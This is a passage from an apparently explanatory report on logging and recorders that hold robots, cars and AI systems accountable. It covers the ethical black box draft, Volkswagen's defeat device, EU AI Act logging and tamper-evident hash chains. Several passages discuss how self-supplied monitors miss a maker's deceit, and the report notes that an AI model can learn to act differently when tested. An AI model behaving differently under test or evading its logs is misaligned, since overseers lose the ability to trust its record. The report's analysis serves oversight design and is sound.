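Storing both the demanded and the actual position helps an investigator distinguish software faults from faults elsewhere in the robot. If the software commanded an arm to stop at 30 degrees and it swung to 60, the fault probably wasn't in the software. The suggested default is to log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, pictures every ten seconds or less often, and commands as they happen. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

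But almost everything on that list is optional. The draft requires an operating record to contain little beyond times, sizes and a checksum, so a maker could comply without logging any sensor reading, movement or decision. The maker or operator chooses what the decision codes mean and may leave the reason blank. The default rate is one entry every two seconds, and a robot moving at walking pace would cover nearly three metres in that time. The draft also sets no minimum storage. Keeping 25 hours of entries, as American airliners must, would mean storing 45,000 at the default rate.

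The checksum, a short number calculated from each record, reveals accidental damage. It gives little protection against tampering because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one to match. The draft also leaves out the hardware.

Winfield (2022) called *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* incomplete and invited comments, so its gaps are understandable, but they would matter if a legislature copied the draft into law unchanged. The Responsible Technology Institute reports that the project behind the draft has presented it to policymakers at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group.

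### Three staged accidents

That project, RoboTIPS, began in 2019 and tested the recorder by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, questioned everyone and read the log. Because the team had written the script, it could check the investigators' conclusions against it, which nobody can do after a real accident.

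In the first scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly person on the kitchen floor while a care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. Winfield reports that in an April 2022 pilot the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, using the log and testimony from witnesses who were not always reliable. He withheld the details so that the team could run the scenario again. RoboTIPS reports another correct answer from the second run, in July 2022, but does not give the findings either.

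*Robot Accident Investigation* had already worked through a fictional version of the same case, which shows what such a log might contribute. The log records that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and asked its owner aloud for help, which she probably didn't understand. It has no entry for her fall, because the robot relied partly on sensors that reported through the hub. The robot's own sensors were also producing bad data, probably because of disinfectant, which came up only in an interview with the cleaner.

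The second scenario, in June 2023, was about a girl's attachment to a robot dog whose behaviour changed because of a software virus. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used the log and the testimony to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

The third has the fullest published account, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). In it, a warehouse worker, Paul, wears a powered suit that helps him lift. He quarrels with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, and a box drops on his face while the suit stops him from raising his hands. His manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

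Once every second, the recorder was meant to store twelve values from the suit's motors and muscle sensors. At the moment of Paul's accident, every reading went to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, and they were right, since the team had disconnected it on purpose. Here the log supplied a cause that the manager's account had missed, and one that cleared Paul of at least part of the blame. (He had still broken the rules by working unsupervised.)

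They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder.

The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but it also reports a point from the debriefing that they could equally mean the recorder had failed. The proposed remedy is a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. An empty file of monitor alerts is ambiguous in the same way, since it may mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor was off.

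The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

These trials are decent evidence that a recorder can help, but they can't show how much, because no second team investigated the same accidents without one. The recorder's advocates also wrote the scenarios, and Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written *Robot Accident Investigation*. An outside team investigating an unplanned fault would be a harder test.

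### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

A separate standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) grades how much a system's makers disclose and to whom. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers software such as chatbots as well as robots. The draft has a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The final version, 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

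For accident investigators, the draft's levels for robots, slightly abbreviated, build on one another:

1. A device records the situation around the robot, so that investigators can play it back.
2. A time-stamped log holds sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs to its motors.
3. The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
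5. The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log.

The exoskeleton investigators were in effect asking for level 5. No general standard for robot logs existed when the IEEE group was writing, so a designer would have struggled to reach level 3. The ethical black box draft could fill that gap, but a robot could follow it and still miss level 3, because the draft makes it optional to log the robot's decisions.

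For users, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave. Higher levels require a robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" A system complies with the standard once it reaches level 1 for any single group, so a robot with a suitable manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and say that a proper statement gives the level for each group. An auditor would want to see that statement.

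Under the standard, an assessment of the ethical risks determines which levels a product needs. In one worked example, a fictional company plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and stops at level 3 for investigators, since the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, a robot that does learn has the greatest need for a log of the reasons for its decisions, though those reasons are also the hardest to log.

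### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Flight recorders work as part of a larger system. The ethical black box proposal supplies a data format and a rehearsed investigation method, but governments and industry would have to supply the rest.

An American airline may not operate a jet airliner without an approved recorder, which must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the online text of the rule, also requires a device for locating the recorder under water. Neither the draft nor IEEE 7001 creates such an obligation for social robots. Cars have their own recorder rules, and the European Union has adopted a logging duty for high-risk AI.

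*Robot Accident Investigation* describes a recorder that would survive an accident, but the exoskeleton's prototype recorder sent its data over Bluetooth to a laptop. For a robot in a living room, crash-proofing the recorder may matter less than keeping the data away from anyone with a motive to change it.

The aviation rule also specifies what the recorder must store. Airliners manufactured after August 2002 must record 88 parameters, and recent Boeing 737s must record 91. The list grew because earlier versions left out data that investigators needed. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) describes two 737 accidents in which the recorders captured too little about the aircraft's motion and control surfaces for investigators to determine a probable cause.

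Manufacturers resisted parts of the longer list. Embraer wanted aircraft with mechanical controls to record either the pilot's input or the position of the control surface, and thought it unnecessary to record the force on the controls. Two other manufacturers estimated that the changes would cost some operators $100,000 an aircraft. The FAA conceded that the upgrades were expensive and might not improve safety immediately, but it still required inputs, positions and forces to be recorded. The robot draft lets makers choose what to record from a list, whereas aviation's list is compulsory. One list could hardly suit both a robot dog and a powered suit, and Winfield's team expects separate standards for different kinds of robot, but someone would still have to overrule makers who wanted to record less.

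After a serious accident, the airline must preserve the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) or the FAA asks. The NTSB investigates accidents, and the FAA writes the rules. Social robots have no equivalent of the NTSB. Winfield and colleagues point out that the family of an injured person would depend largely on the manufacturer's goodwill. They propose a team made up of an independent lead investigator, independent experts and one of the manufacturer's senior engineers, who would help with the data. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) suggests a driverless-car equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators.

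*Robot Accident Investigation* also notes that information from major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or pursue legal claims, so that staff will speak openly. The black box proposal is less clear on this point. Its 2017 version is meant to provide accountability as well as explanation, and under IEEE 7001 lawyers are expected to draw on the information investigators have. Explanation and accountability are both reasonable aims, but they conflict when most fields are optional, because a maker who expects the log to be used in court has a reason to record as little as the standard allows. Compulsory fields would remove much of that problem, whichever purpose the law put first.

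Finally, the aviation industry shares its lessons, under the motto "anybody's accident is everybody's accident". Airlines also investigate hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses themselves each year. Robotics lacks even a reliable count of accidents. Winfield and colleagues found 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal, in an American workplace safety database going back to 1984, while another federal agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. A common log format would make accidents easier to compare if robot makers shared their logs.

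### Recording what a learned system did

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* claims that a record of an ethical governor's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This is nearly true for a governor built from explicit rules. If Arkin's drone had bombed the funeral, an investigator could have used the log to trace the decision to the missing landmark assertion.

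The investigator would next want to know why the drone missed the cemetery. If a neural network had interpreted the picture, a recorder of inputs and outputs would hold the picture and the wrong label, but not the many calculations that led from one to the other. Those calculations use numbers that the network acquired in training, and no single step need correspond to a rule that a person could read. Even a complete log of those numbers might not explain the mistake. Winfield and Jirotka called it "more or less impossible" to find out why a network makes a particular decision by examining its structure. They said a recorder would greatly help, but did not guarantee an answer.

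In the same journal issue, Kroll (2018) argued the opposite in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The disagreement depends partly on what needs explaining. An investigator may learn who trained a network, on what data and for what purpose, and whether anyone tested it on cemeteries. That may be enough to assign responsibility, but it would not explain why the network got a particular label wrong.

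Adding a "reason" field to the log does not solve this problem. In a simple rule-based robot, "avoid obstacle right" can be the actual condition that triggered the turn. In a learned system, a further process would have to generate the reason, which could be wrong. The IEEE group likewise worried that a system's self-generated explanations might add bias or error to the report.

Another way to look for a cause is why-because analysis, which *Robot Accident Investigation* adopts. It tests whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. An investigator with an exact copy of the network and its inputs could, for example, remove a shadow from the picture and check whether the network now recognises the cemetery. That would identify a cause without anyone having to read the network's internal numbers. But the black box draft makes the robot's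 version number optional and suggests saving a picture only every ten seconds, so the investigator might have neither the right network nor the right picture. If the robot kept learning in use, the investigator would also need a copy of the network from just before the accident, and the draft has no field for one.

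## Cars that were required to monitor and record themselves

Robot makers can still leave the recorder out, but American rules have required on-board diagnostics in new cars since the mid-1990s. The car's computer checks the parts that keep the exhaust clean, such as the catalyst and its sensors. If a part fails, or wears so badly that emissions would pass a set threshold, the computer must light a warning lamp and store a fault code. Any garage with a standard scanner can plug it into the car and read the code.

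A fault code that points to a failed sensor saves a mechanic from testing each part in turn, and the driver learns about a fault that may make no noise or smell. Many American states also let inspectors read the codes of newer cars instead of measuring the exhaust. This assumes that a car with no fault codes meets emissions limits, which was false for hundreds of thousands of Volkswagens.

### No fault codes, and 35 times the limit

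The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The engineers took three cars whose makers had certified them to the same federal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful group of pollutants. They scanned each car's computer and found no fault codes, then drove the cars with portable measuring equipment on board along five Californian routes, on motorways, in cities and up and down a mountain road. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory, on rollers, using the official driving cycle.

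| Car | Fault codes | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | None | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | None | Not part of the laboratory tests | Mostly within the limit, but about 10 times over it in the hills |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The official cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher, while the road tests began with a warm engine. That difference alone should have made the road figures lower.

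The engineers also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so the car would have passed a road test limited to those stretches.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with the worst emissions as Volkswagens. By then, the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* had announced that the state and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had both opened investigations, and that the EPA was formally accusing the company of breaking the law.

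According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. Such software is known as a defeat device and is illegal under American law. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of NOx. The EPA's case covered about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, including Audis and Porsches.

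In early November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting a second device to its larger diesel engines in the model years 2014 to 2016. Seventeen days later, company officials told the agency that every such engine sold in the United States since 2009 had one. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion for civil claims that included customs fraud. This was in addition to an earlier multi-billion-dollar settlement.

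### Why the warning lamp stayed off

The diagnostic system checked for broken parts and could not determine whether the engine software's instructions were legal. When the software reduced the activity of the emission controls, the system detected no fault because the controls were following their instructions.

Volkswagen also supplied both the software that ran the engine and the software that decided what counted as a fault. Even a conscientious engineer who didn't know about the defeat device would have tuned the diagnostics to the car's normal behaviour, which included the cheating. An engineer who did know could have made sure that the warning lamp stayed off. In a reactor designer's terms, the company's decision to cheat was the single fault that defeated both control and protection, and a second or third monitor from the same company would have shared it.

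A stricter rule could have required cars to measure and report their own NOx emissions. That would catch more worn-out catalysts and make cheating harder, since someone would have to falsify a number as well as hide a mode of operation. But the reading would still pass through the manufacturer's software before anyone else saw it. A monitor supplied by the regulated company is good for detecting neglect and accidents, which the company also wants to know about, but poor for detecting deceit by the company itself.

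The West Virginia tests worked because Volkswagen controlled neither the instruments nor the route, and because the engineers measured the exhaust itself rather than relying on the car's onboard diagnostics. The diagnostics were still useful, because the clean scans suggested that the cars had no broken components, which made it harder to blame the excess emissions on a bad catalyst or poor maintenance. The scans were probably correct on the narrow question of whether a known part had failed.

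This case does not show that independent testing can be relied on to catch this sort of thing. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, recalled that the team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and that luck played a major role. He credited California's regulator with carrying the work forward. A university could hardly have done that alone, because it has no power to make a car company explain itself. The first affected models dated from 2009, five years before the report.

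Within a week of first accusing Volkswagen, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its regular checks. The EPA and California also reviewed Volkswagen's proposed repairs. They approved most and rejected one, for Passats with manual gearboxes. Equivalent checks on AI may be harder, because a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to.

### Recording who was driving

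Emission diagnostics monitor a car's parts. Once a car can steer itself, investigators also need to know whether the person or the software was driving, which ordinary crash recorders were not designed to record.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world. Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within limits on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. Every car with such a system must carry a log, called a "data storage system for automated driving". Another UNECE rule, *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), covers crash recorders.

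| | Automated-driving log (Regulation 157) | Crash recorder (Regulation 160) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | The system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, overrules the driver's input, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure | The car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag or pedestrian-protection device fires |
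| What it stores | A code for the event, and the reason for it | Measurements from just before and during the crash, such as speed |
| Date and time | Yes, to the second | No |
| Location, sound and pictures | Not required | Excluded |

Suppose a driver switches the system on in a motorway jam at 17:20:05. At 17:41:30 the log records a request for the driver to take over, with the reason "driver unavailable". At 17:41:40 the car begins to stop, which is the earliest the rule normally allows after an unanswered request. At 17:41:43 it detects a collision. These entries show an investigator that the software had been driving for over twenty minutes and that the driver did not respond to a warning for ten seconds. The crash recorder can show the car's speed. Neither record would show what the cameras captured or why the car failed to avoid whatever it hit.

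The lane-keeping system may not switch on unless its log is working, and it must ask the driver to take over if the log fails during a journey. A car with a failed log should therefore not be driving itself, which makes the doubt over the exoskeleton's row of zeros much less likely to arise. Regulation 160 has a smaller safeguard of the same kind, which requires the crash recorder to store the fact that a sensor has failed. The lane-keeping rule deserves copying, and a law on AI agents could likewise forbid an agent to act while its log is down.

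Other provisions are looser. The log needs "adequate protection against manipulation". The rule gives anti-tampering design as an example but sets no specific test. New entries overwrite the oldest, and the maker documents the log's capacity. The responsible working party was considering a minimum of 2,500 time stamps, which it equated with six months of use. The rule allows time stamps to be wrong by a second, in which a car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres, but the log must keep entries with the same time stamp in their proper order.

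Access to the log depends on national law, but the regulation requires that people can read it through a standard interface, the same socket that garages use for fault codes, and that the maker publishes instructions. After a crash, an investigator must be able to download the last thirty seconds of the log and the crash recorder's data. Where privacy law requires it, the download replaces dates and times with the number of seconds before the crash.

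Regulation 160 is meant to improve crash investigation and make vehicle design safer, though its stated purpose is not evidence that it does either. The UN working party took a similar view of the automated-driving log in 2022. According to its minutes, reproduced by the regulatory archive GlobalAutoRegs, the working party accepted that the data could help settle liability but said that this was not the main goal. After a fatal crash, however, the courts will want any data the car recorded.

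### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a young couple beside their parked truck (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

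According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that worked from the trial transcript, the car packed its camera video, crash-recorder data and other streams into one file within about three minutes and sent the file to Tesla. Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui write in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did after uploading.

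Two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, on a visit that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. One of the computers, the Autopilot unit, still contained the file. A technician worked on the other, copied some data to a memory stick and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

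For years Tesla told the victims' side that it did not have the file. In 2024 the victims' lawyers recovered the units from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to check its contents. The hacker objected because a restart can set off software updates that might overwrite the evidence. He worked from an exact copy of the memory instead and found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it just after the crash.

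The missing file has at least two explanations. The trade site Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said that it would never have hidden data that helped its case. An Autopilot engineer testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken deliberate action to delete the server's copy, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement in court that its servers had held the data all along. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* records that the plaintiffs asked for penalties under the rules on withheld evidence and that Tesla opposed the request. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately failed to produce the data, but she made it repay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it. Her finding should carry more weight than Electrek's.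 It also means that a family can lose access to the central record of a death for five years without anyone proving bad faith.

Both sides then used the file. The hacker turned it into an annotated video, in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but keeps planning a path straight through the truck. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Smith argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. At 62 miles an hour the car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so Smith's argument holds only if an attentive driver would have seen the danger well before that frame, which is plausible for a road that ends in signs and reflectors. The record narrowed the dispute to what the car should have done with what it detected, but it could not establish how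 much of the blame belonged to McGee.

In August 2025 the jury put Tesla's share of the blame at 33 per cent and awarded damages against it that the press reported as $243 million. The company's motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025), lists $200 million in punitive damages and $42.3 million in compensation. Tesla also argues that the judge should not have let the jury hear the evidence about the data dispute. This argument has some force, because a juror who thinks a company hid evidence may punish it for that rather than for the design of its car. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute had significantly affected the verdict.

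Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

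### Who holds the record

The police in Florida had the Autopilot unit, with the file inside it, for most of those five years but could not read the file. Tesla could have read it but said it could not find it. A law that requires a company to keep a record therefore has to specify who stores the record, who can read it without the company's help, and when anyone may delete it.

Regulation 160 partly addresses this for crash recorders. The data must stay in the vehicle until someone lawfully retrieves it or newer data replaces it, and if an airbag has fired, the recorder must prevent the entry from being overwritten. Tesla's file was much more detailed than the records the regulation covers. If the same lock had applied to it, the car could not have marked its copy for deletion minutes after the crash.

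Keeping the only copy in the car has drawbacks too. A fire can destroy it, and a manufacturer that receives data from every crash can spot a fault that no single owner would notice. The obvious compromise is to keep one copy in the car and another with the manufacturer, so that neither can be lost or deleted unnoticed. In the Tesla case, both copies existed at first, but the plaintiffs succeeded only because the car's copy had not been completely deleted.

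Security measures can also prevent investigators from getting the data. The hacker told the Post that Tesla had since tightened its controls, and that he would not be able to extract the data after a similar crash today. The same controls might well stop someone from forging a crash record. Regulation 157 requires a protected log with a standard socket and published instructions. This approach seems better because it blocks changes to the record without making the manufacturer the only one who can read it.

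Regulators are now extending these duties to cars with no driver. In June 2026 the UNECE forum approved rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require a data storage system, an audited system for managing safety, and continued reporting once the cars are on the road. An amendment proposed that spring, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, would require cars to store camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The Benavides plaintiffs had spent years looking for images of that kind.

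Parts suppliers are less keen. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from their European trade association, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. This objection is stronger against open-ended logging of everything the sensors detect than against storing fourteen seconds of video per incident, which looks like a modest burden for a car that already processes video continuously. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the main regulation a draft. The regulation becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries and other parties object within six months.

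Most AI systems resemble the Tesla case more than the crash-recorder case. A chatbot or software agent usually runs in a data centre, so after an incident there is no wreck for the police to collect or forgotten chip for a hacker to copy. Unless the law or a customer's contract requires a second copy of the log to be kept elsewhere, an investigator has to ask the company for it and accept what the company finds.

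## The European Union's logging rule and what a tamper-evident log proves

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers and users of some AI systems to keep logs that investigators can request. The duty covers two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading students, policing and border control. An AI system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product listed in Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

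According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls under Annex III only if its maker intends it for a listed use. General chatbots and coding agents therefore usually fall outside the logging rule, even highly capable ones from frontier developers. Splitting a high-risk task among several agents doesn't avoid the rule, because the guidelines treat agents that jointly carry out such a task as a single system.

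### Events, but no ethical judgements

The Act's main logging rule, Article 12, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*, an online copy of the text). The log must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment, helping the provider (the company that makes the system) monitor it after release, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so the provider mostly decides.

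The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If a camera at a railway station matches a passer-by to a wanted man, an investigator can later retrieve the picture and the names of the officers who checked it. An auditor who knew the true identities of the people matched could calculate what share of the matches were wrong, but not the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, because the Act does not require the log to include the faces that did not match, or even the number of faces scanned. Leaving out those faces protects the privacy of everyone else at the station.

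Article 12 does not require a system to make or log ethical judgements. A hiring system's log might record that the system gave an applicant 43 points and rejected her at 14:02, but contain no sign that a person or a program had considered whether the rejection was fair. The Act does not oblige anyone to fit a monitor like Arkin's ethical governor. If a provider chose to fit one, the monitor's alerts would probably count as events relevant to risk, and the provider would then have to log them.

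The Act relies on people for judgement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. According to *Article 26*, the European Commission's summary of deployers' duties, deployers must supply competent human oversight and tell providers and the authorities about risks and incidents. An event log alone won't show that anyone did this. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. It wants to see who the named reviewer is, what they have the authority to decide, when they must step in, how they escalate a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Arkin's responsibility advisor would have recorded much of this for armed drones.

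The Act also requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise (*Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 26, reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets the matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. A small firm that rents a hiring tool over the internet may control no logs, in which case the whole duty falls on the provider.

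### When the maker may assess itself

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system and sometimes on harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Outside assessors are called notified bodies.

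| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and policing tools | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has applied harmonised standards | The provider, if it wishes |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law specifies. If that law lets a maker who follows harmonised standards avoid a notified body, the maker must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements |

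Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps for a provider that assesses itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for the AI system, and checks its design and development process. A hiring system could therefore go on sale without any outsider confirming that its log works.

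Authorities can still investigate afterwards. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission's AI Office strong powers to do so for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI in very large online platforms. The Office can demand access to the system, inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors. It can also fine a company that obstructs an inspection up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. An auditor with these powers would depend much less on a company's goodwill than the Benavides family did.

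The retention period may still be too short for such an auditor. The Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement ends, but a company may lawfully have deleted the relevant log after six months. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant on 1 March and she begins to suspect discrimination in October. The company could have deleted the log of her rejection at the start of September. The Office can order a company to retain data, but the order helps only if the Office learns of the problem before the company deletes the data.

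### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the rules. Annex III systems were due to comply in August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027, while Annex I systems have until 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a company could launch a hiring tool without a log in November 2027 and keep selling it for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

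The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already included cars. Most of the Act, including Article 12, does not apply directly to products in that section, so neither a factory robot nor a driverless car has to keep a log under Article 12. Any such duty would have to come from the rules for machines or vehicles. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product laws protect people well enough to relax specific AI requirements, which could include logging.

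Missing standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The remaining standards matter because authorities presume that a provider following a harmonised standard has met the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

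Two documents are meant to fill in the details of logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and ties it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office, still listed both as under development in July. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, six months before the first providers must comply.

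The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on which events to log, how long to store them, and how to protect the log and the privacy of people in it. Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to log, which would help with the fault investigators found in the exoskeleton's recorder, where nobody had thought to include a heartbeat.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, a draft can now skip its final vote if the consultation result is positive, and that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. An error that someone spots during the consultation might therefore remain in the first edition of the logging standard. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development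 of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are written. Openness matters more than usual here because Article 12 leaves so much to the standard.

Frontier developers' models come under different rules, and the main guide to these is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories promise to document each model and keep the documents for ten years after its release. For the most capable models, they also promise to monitor risks after release and to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Unlike Article 12, the Code involves outsiders, but it mostly produces documents about a model rather than a record of its actions. The Code also gives signatories no presumption of conformity, and European Parliament Research found that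 by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

### A hash chain by hand

Article 12 does not mention tampering. A company that keeps its log in an ordinary file can edit it, and an auditor may find no trace of the edit. A tamper-evident log is built so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to an input, or to find two inputs with the same hash.

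In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash. A toy hash could add the new entry to the previous hash, multiply the sum by 37, and keep the last three digits. Suppose an AI agent makes three payments, of £20, £900 and £45, and the chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | (0 + 20) × 37 = 740 | 740 |
| 2 | £900 | (740 + 900) × 37 = 60,680 | 680 |
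| 3 | £45 | (680 + 45) × 37 = 26,825 | 825 |

Now suppose someone tries to hide the large payment by changing £900 to £90. An auditor who repeats the second calculation gets (740 + 90) × 37 = 30,710, so the hash should be 710. The log still has 680, so the auditor knows that something is wrong.

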